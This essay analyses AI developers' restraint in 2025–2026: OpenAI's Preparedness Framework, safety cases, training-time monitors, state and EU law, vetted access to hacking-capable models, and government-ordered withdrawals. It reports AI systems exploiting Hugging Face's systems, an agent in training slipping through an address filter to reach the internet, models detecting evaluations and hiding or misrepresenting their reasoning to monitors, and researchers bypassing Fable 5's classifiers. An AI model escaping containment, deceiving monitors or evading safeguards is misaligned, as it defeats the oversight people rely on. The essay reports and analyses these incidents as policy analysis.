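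Finding unexpected problems takes people and often time. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. A longer period also lets testers check whether the developer's corrections worked, as Paul Röttger did with GPT-4. Former OpenAI staff also complained that the company sometimes tested earlier versions of a model and launched a later one. OpenAI answered that the versions were essentially identical, though by its own account the tested and launched versions of GPT-4 were not.

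Within days of the Financial Times article, OpenAI formally adopted a mix of the two methods. It runs automated tests on every model its rules cover and has experts do "deep dives" when it wants more evidence. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can now improve its reasoning models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needs tests that can keep up. A small update does not need six months of examination if an almost identical model has already had it. But many small updates could add up to a large change that no expert has examined as a whole.

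OpenAI also narrowed the range of subjects its main safety rules cover. Its experts had tested GPT-4 for propaganda, but in April 2025 the company moved persuasion from those rules to its usage policies and misuse investigations. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that a compulsory test for disinformation had become voluntary. OpenAI moved self-replication and nuclear weapons, which GPT-4's testers had also examined, to a list of subjects for further research. It argued that nuclear work needs scarce materials and classified knowledge, and that the theory of how a self-replicating model would cause disaster was not yet developed enough to set formal limits.

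### Missing and late reports

Outsiders would worry less about shorter testing if they could read what the developer had tested. OpenAI published GPT-4's system card on launch day, but it didn't publish GPT-4o's until 8 August 2024, almost three months after releasing the model.

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, a model for developers that was particularly good at programming, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get one. The next day OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". The two statements are consistent only because OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models.

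Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said it had tested the model beforehand. Critics said the card lacked detail. According to TIME, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in August of breaking a promise of openness it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before.

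In both cases, outsiders lost the chance to check the developer's tests while people were already using the models, though neither case shows that the developer skipped those tests. A late report also cannot help a business decide at launch whether to adopt the model.

### What makes OpenAI hold a model back

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, nine months after launching GPT-4. It had not stated in advance which test results would stop GPT-4's launch. The framework specifies test results that would stop a launch for abilities that could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

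The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three fields. A model reaches "High" if it greatly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a person with basic technical training real help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process through connected equipment |
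| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Improving AI | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Automates AI research fully, or keeps progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months |

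A model that reaches the High level in biology or hacking must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it to customers. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI reaches a decision in four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available tools, and compare the scores with levels chosen beforehand.
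2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the results. It can decide that the model has or has not crossed a limit, or ask for a deep dive.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough.
4. OpenAI's management accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, under the oversight of a committee of the board.

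The committee can delay a release, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). This is an improvement on the informal weighing of risks and benefits that OpenAI described for GPT-4. It also makes sense to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because users may find a way around the refusals. OpenAI treats even these results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use models.

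The third step is the weak point. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for this. The group that judges whether safeguards meet the standard works for the company, and management can overrule it. Under the framework, the group can also clear a model on automated tests alone, without a deep dive.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, a rating it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026 it warned that Astra might have reached it, and on 18 August it was still only promising a revision. The limit did lead OpenAI to pause part of the work and strengthen its security. But the company had to work out what a Critical model required when it already had one, and it launched Astra two days after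 confirming the rating.

### When a competitor releases first

The framework also contains an exception for competition. In its summary of the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the competitor's.

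A safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same help elsewhere, as with GPT-3's usage rules. It would be odd for a company to ignore this.

A second dangerous model can still add to the danger. It may be easier to use or reach more people, and it reduces the benefit of the first developer correcting its mistake. OpenAI would have to estimate this extra risk itself while losing customers to a less careful company.

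The requirement to stay stricter than the competitor is also a weak limit, because OpenAI could meet it at every step and still give up most of its safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a competitor released a similar model with safeguards rated 4, OpenAI could drop to 5. If another competitor then released one at 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. Only the condition about overall risk could stop this decline.

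OpenAI did not invoke this exception in its August 2026 posts about Astra. If it ever does, outsiders have some chance of noticing because the company is required to announce any change, provided that it keeps its word.

Anthropic's rules have moved in the same direction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the new text, Anthropic argues that the world might be less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while less careful ones continued.

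Whether Anthropic's position is right depends on who would take the lead and whether any other company would pause too. A pause by the most careful company could leave the most advanced models to others. But in 2019, companies delayed their own versions of GPT-2 partly out of respect for OpenAI's decision, so one company's example can have some influence. Anthropic's position is at least consistent with its June 2026 call for a global pause, which would bind its competitors too.

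OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a competitor has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of what competitors might do during the pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and schedules for testing among the features that such policies share. At both companies, a commitment that looked firm before anyone had to act on it has become more conditional.

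### From test results to safety cases

OpenAI's rules for GPT-4 and its immediate successors were based on the assumption that the main danger began when customers got the model. This proved wrong in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models exploited Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve. Testing a model for a long time is not necessarily cautious if the model can do damage during the tests.

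OpenAI therefore also monitors its strongest models during training. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of wrongdoing such as data theft. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

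OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. That is presumably a far larger sacrifice than paying outside experts to test GPT-4, though OpenAI also needs the monitoring to protect itself from its own models.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that the company write structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it cannot yet make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

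A safety case differs from a set of test scores because its author has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. Take the claim that criminals will not use a model to make a biological weapon. Using the kinds of argument listed in OpenAI's framework, a developer could claim that:

- the model refuses such requests, even when people try to trick it;
- monitors catch those who get past the refusals before they can do serious harm;
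- the people who have access are unlikely to attempt it.

A safety case needs evidence for each claim and for how the claims combine. If 1 in 100 dangerous requests gets past the refusals and the monitors miss 1 in 10, only 1 in 1,000 succeeds, provided the two kinds of failure are unrelated. But a request disguised as harmless homework might get past both, so the true figure could be close to 1 in 100. Separate test results would not reveal this, but a good safety case would have to address it.

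OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's current controls on 18 November 2026. They cover research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers, and a model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. The new system also includes safety cases. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

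The review before staff use would have changed little for GPT-4, whose main risks came from how the public might use it. The review matters for a model that can hack, because employees give such models access to valuable systems. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also had to undergo an alignment evaluation that could block its internal use.

Outsiders also have some part in testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They get a secure workspace there and can talk to employees. OpenAI has also set rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. In 2023, ARC could neither fine-tune GPT-4 nor test the launch version, so closer access is an improvement. It will help most if the assessors can examine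 the final model and report before the launch.

OpenAI may meanwhile have weakened its preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). A reorganisation could explain both accounts. Outsiders would need to know who does the work now, and how many people do it, to judge whether any change mattered.

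### What the law requires

When OpenAI tested GPT-4, American law did not require it to publish the results. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they launch a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

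SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but developers still write them. Developers can also weaken their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version with their reasons. OpenAI could therefore use its exception for competition without breaking the law.

Under California's Act, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. That threshold is much lower than the thousands of victims in OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". But the Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. As developers learn to reach the same abilities with less computation, some dangerous models may not be covered.

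New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It too requires them to publish safety frameworks, and they must report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits.

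The European Union's AI Act makes testing compulsory for the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers have had to evaluate these models, including by trying to make them fail, and to reduce any risks serious enough to affect society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety report on a model before putting the model on the market.

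In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its safety work and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, OpenAI says, in some cases to internal models that might evade its oversight.

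None of these four laws sets a minimum testing time. A developer could test a model for three days and still comply if the evaluation was otherwise adequate and honestly reported. A fixed period would be easy to enforce, but it would treat a minor update like a new model, and a company could let the time pass without doing more testing. Audits are a better way to check whether the work was thorough, though Illinois will not require them for another year.

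The laws also change what counts as restraint. OpenAI chose to publish a system card for GPT-4 and got some credit for it. California now requires large developers to publish similar reports, so only what they do beyond that requirement can be evidence of restraint.

### Models that recognise tests

Longer or more frequent tests help only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use, which has become harder to assume. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that notices a test may not behave better because of it, but a good result is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave with real users.

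Reading a model's written reasoning, one way to check its behaviour, is also becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Astra that awareness of evaluations limits what its alignment tests can establish, and that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because it could not rely on pre-release tests alone, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools.

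## Limiting the strongest models to vetted users or to internal use

When tests cannot reliably show how a model will behave, its developer can reduce the possible harm by letting fewer people use it. OpenAI did so in 2020, when it admitted GPT-3's first customers from a waiting list. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic went back to choosing users for models that were good at hacking, and the US government began to help choose those users.

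### Gates by user, capability and date

OpenAI gated GPT-3's private beta by user, choosing which applicants got access. A gate by capability lets everyone in but withholds something the model can do, as when OpenAI launched GPT-4 without letting the public send it images. A gate by date gives some people access before others. For example, paying ChatGPT users got GPT-4 in March 2023, while API customers in general waited until July.

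Hacking is hard to prevent just by limiting what a model can do. Someone who asks a model to find the flaws in a program may own the program or may want to break into it, and the two requests can be identical. A filter that sees only the text has to allow both or block both. A developer that checks who is asking can help the owner, but it has to judge people and will turn away many who meant no harm. Delaying a wider release requires less judgement, but it protects people only if they use the time to repair their systems.

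### Claude Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public. To give defenders a head start on attackers, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave access to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that Amazon's cloud business, which hosted the model for approved customers, gave priority to companies the internet depends on and to open-source maintainers. The project began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

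On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, released to everyone, was the same underlying model with much stricter safeguards, chiefly classifiers that block requests about hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

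This "safety margin" makes the filter harder to trick. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger and harmful ones score above 70. If it blocks everything above 70, a trick that lowers a score by 20 points lets through a request that would otherwise score 85. If it blocks everything above 40, the same trick fails, but it also refuses customers' harmless requests that score between 40 and 70.

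Outside the risky fields, the public version performs almost as well as the restricted one. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for the restricted version of the company's November model and 74.6% for the public version.

The general public therefore waited about two months for a model of this class and still cannot get the version with fewer safeguards, though security teams and life scientists can now apply for it through verification programmes. Anthropic gave up some sales by limiting the first release to so few users. It also doubled the staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, a rule it said was costly. These are fairly good signs of restraint, although Anthropic also had a selfish reason to be careful, since it would have suffered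 if its model had helped someone attack a power grid.

### OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity

OpenAI planned broader access. In April it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer security tasks, and planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

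By 7 May the scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, had three levels of access, described in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards. Verified defenders got fewer refusals when they reviewed code, analysed malware or checked whether a fix had worked. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help with authorised attacks on their own systems.

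OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse members' requests less often, and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. OpenAI still blocked requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. From 1 June it also required individuals with access to the most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, since anyone who stole a member's login would have that member's privileges. OpenAI said it gave government evaluators in the United States and Britain access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

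The company set no date for ending these limits. It expected to widen access as it got better at checking who its users were, which systems they were working on and whether they had permission.

### How the US government became a gatekeeper

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It provided for a voluntary scheme in which the government could assess a powerful new model for up to 30 days before the developer shared it with trusted partners. An earlier proposal had allowed 90 days. The government would use a classified process to decide which models the scheme covered. The law firm Fenwick's guide, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, points out that the public may wait longer than 30 days, because a wider release usually follows the partners' trial.

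Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also called them. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down.

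At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order under export-control law. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way.

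Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. If they were right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers.

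The administration saw Anthropic's reaction as part of the problem. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident, and that the administration would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or paused access. An official said other models were not national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level. Developers of any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its defences first. David Sacks, a White House adviser, hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

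Officials had reason to worry that a narrow trick might lead to a broader one, and they had only hours to judge the risk. But according to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. The order also did not specify the danger.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

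According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, the first such request made before a release. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access one customer at a time.

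OpenAI had judged the model ready for a wider launch. The model found flaws in tests on two web browsers but did not build a complete attack by itself, which kept it below OpenAI's "Critical" level. The company had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to look for tricks that would defeat its safeguards generally. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said this kind of government control should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. The government cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

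| Model | Who got access | Ground | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Nearly 50 Glasswing partners, then about 150 more | Skill at hacking; time for defenders | About two months, until Fable 5 brought a safeguarded model to the public |
| Mythos 5 to 5.2, from June 2026 | Vetted organisations | Skill at hacking and biology | Still in force, though more can apply |
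| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May 2026 | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Fewer refusals of risky security work | No end date at launch |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Around 20 companies | A government request | At least 12 days, until officials cleared a broad launch |

Anthropic's limit on Mythos Preview can count as restraint because the company chose it. OpenAI called its cooperation in limiting GPT-5.6 voluntary, as Fortune (2026) reported, but Altman told the public it was "bad news" and that the company had been planning an open launch, so that limit mostly can't count as restraint.

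### The argument that this is licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a de facto licensing system. He made the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. He noted that the order stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, but within a month the government had removed one company's models from the market and another company had waited for permission to launch. Conner thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

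Trump's opponents on the left were not the only critics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted involuntary preapproval when Trump signed the order, and treated the two cases as proof. An analysis in Just Security argued that officials could not lawfully impose licensing through an order that invoked no statute, and that courts would block any attempt. But the government instead used its export-control powers for Fable 5.

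The administration responds that the scheme is voluntary and that it acted against a particular danger. Trump has also shown little interest in slowing the industry. In September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Conner's description is fair for the most capable models. A company needs a licence before it acts and faces a penalty if it goes ahead without one. Anthropic didn't need permission on 9 June, but it learned three days later that the government's silence gave it no protection. Any developer with a similar model now has a strong reason to ask first. But an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and then declined to release it, so outsiders don't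 know which models it covers or whether developers may share them with foreign governments. Conner warns that a president could secretly give his own party's committee early access to a model and refuse it to the other party.

Conner accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Their disagreement with the administration is mainly about the lack of rules.

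### Models that stay inside the company

None of these restrictions controls what a developer does with its own model. In 2020 that hardly mattered, because GPT-3 could only produce text and OpenAI's staff were unlikely to use it for spam. Models in 2026 can write and run programs for hours, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that they can do damage before release.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the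 problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

Mills cited anonymous sources and did not report what share of the staff agreed with them, but their account fits what the companies have disclosed. In August, Altman said unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

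One proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell products made with their help. For example, if a company used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, it could publish the proof without letting outsiders use the model to write a cyberattack on a bank.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It had already delayed the initial training of one recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

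Anthropic is right that secrecy removes only some of the danger. Criminals can't misuse a private model through an API, but it can still escape its test environment, and someone may still try to steal it. Keeping it private also leaves fewer outsiders who could notice that something is wrong. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into internal use.

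### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has twice stopped work on unreleased models. It announced the first pause on 18 August, though Condon says work stopped in July. The attack on Hugging Face and the early warning about Astra's hacking abilities prompted the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company said it used the time to strengthen and attack its research systems and to monitor more of the work. It isolated risky programs from one another and from the internet, so that a break-in to one would not give access to the rest. After the two weeks, its largest planned training run and many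 jobs involving Astra remained on hold.

These measures did not prevent the next failure. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its safety case had assumed the model could not get online. The company stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

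Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with training cut off from the internet. For everything except the failed run, the halt may have lasted only about six days, since Condon places the decision to halt development hours after another disclosure on Friday 25 September.

| | GPT-4's delay | First pause of 2026 | Second pause of 2026 |
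|---|---|---|---|
| What set it off | A plan to test and adjust the model | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | An agent that reached the internet |
| What stopped | The public launch | Some reinforcement learning, and work in insecure systems | Training, evaluation and tool use for the strongest models |
| Length | 7 months, perhaps 4 of them avoidable | 2 weeks, longer for some work | Up to 11 days |
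| What changed first | Refusal training and other safeguards | Isolation and wider monitoring | Training without live internet access |

GPT-4's delay was much longer than the pauses of 2026, but each month of delay mattered less in 2022 because competitors were further behind. An open-weight model matched GPT-4 about 16 months after its launch. If four months of the delay were avoidable, OpenAI gave up 4 of a possible 20 months of lead over open-weight models, or 20%. The 2026 pauses add up to at most 25 days. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the first proprietary model to reach the same score. If the pauses delayed OpenAI's releases by their full length and left it with a 93-day lead, the company gave up 25 of a possible 118 days, or 21%.

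By this rough measure, the two sacrifices were similar in size. The figure for 2026 could be too high, because other research continued, or too low, because some work stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also has to pay for ongoing monitoring, which GPT-4's delay did not require.

The motives are harder to compare. OpenAI planned GPT-4's delay while the model was harming nobody, whereas both pauses followed incidents that could have led to lawsuits or government action. Any sensible company would stop a training run that had escaped its controls. OpenAI's decision in September to halt every other run on its most capable models as well is better evidence of restraint, because those runs had not yet gone wrong. According to Axios, Anthropic did not follow the August pause, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that had made the pause necessary.

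### Who gains from vetted access

Vetted access is most useful when defenders can repair their systems before attackers get an equally good model. Open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, the first Glasswing partners had until between August and November 2026 to make repairs before an open-weight model caught up, and those who joined later had less time. That is long enough to fix much widely used software, but owners of old hospital or factory equipment may take years to install a repair. Publishing a repair can also reveal the flaw, as GLM-5.3's attacks on unpatched copies of Firefox showed.

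Approving fewer accounts is safer but leaves more defenders without help. Suppose one in 2,000 approved accounts belongs to a criminal despite the checks. With 200 accounts, the chance of admitting at least one criminal is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰, or about 10%. With 5,000 accounts, it is about 92%. Anthropic's early policy was closer to the first case and OpenAI's to the second, although each of Anthropic's partners may have had many employees using the model. OpenAI could reply that it can close a criminal's account, and that helping thousands more defenders may be worth the risk.

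Glasswing first benefited mostly large American companies. Choosing them makes sense for security because they maintain software that billions of people use, and Anthropic later extended the project to more than fifteen countries. But early partners also learn to use the strongest model before their competitors can. A small security firm that competes with CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, could reasonably object. The June export order made access even more unequal because it based access on nationality instead of conduct.

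Outsiders also have to trust the developer's account of its restrictions, because they cannot easily check whom it rejected, whether a partner used the model only for defence, or what the company's own staff did with it. They also cannot always tell whether a limit serves safety or the developer's business. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it secretly limited how well the model could help with AI research. Researchers accused the company of sabotage, and it dropped the secret limits by the next day (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

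Those limits may have had a safety reason. According to Axios, Anthropic had warned that same month about models that improve themselves. But Anthropic's competitors also do AI research, and its own researchers presumably kept the unrestricted version. Keeping a model entirely internal would give its developer an even greater advantage, because the company could use it to build the next model while rivals worked with weaker tools.
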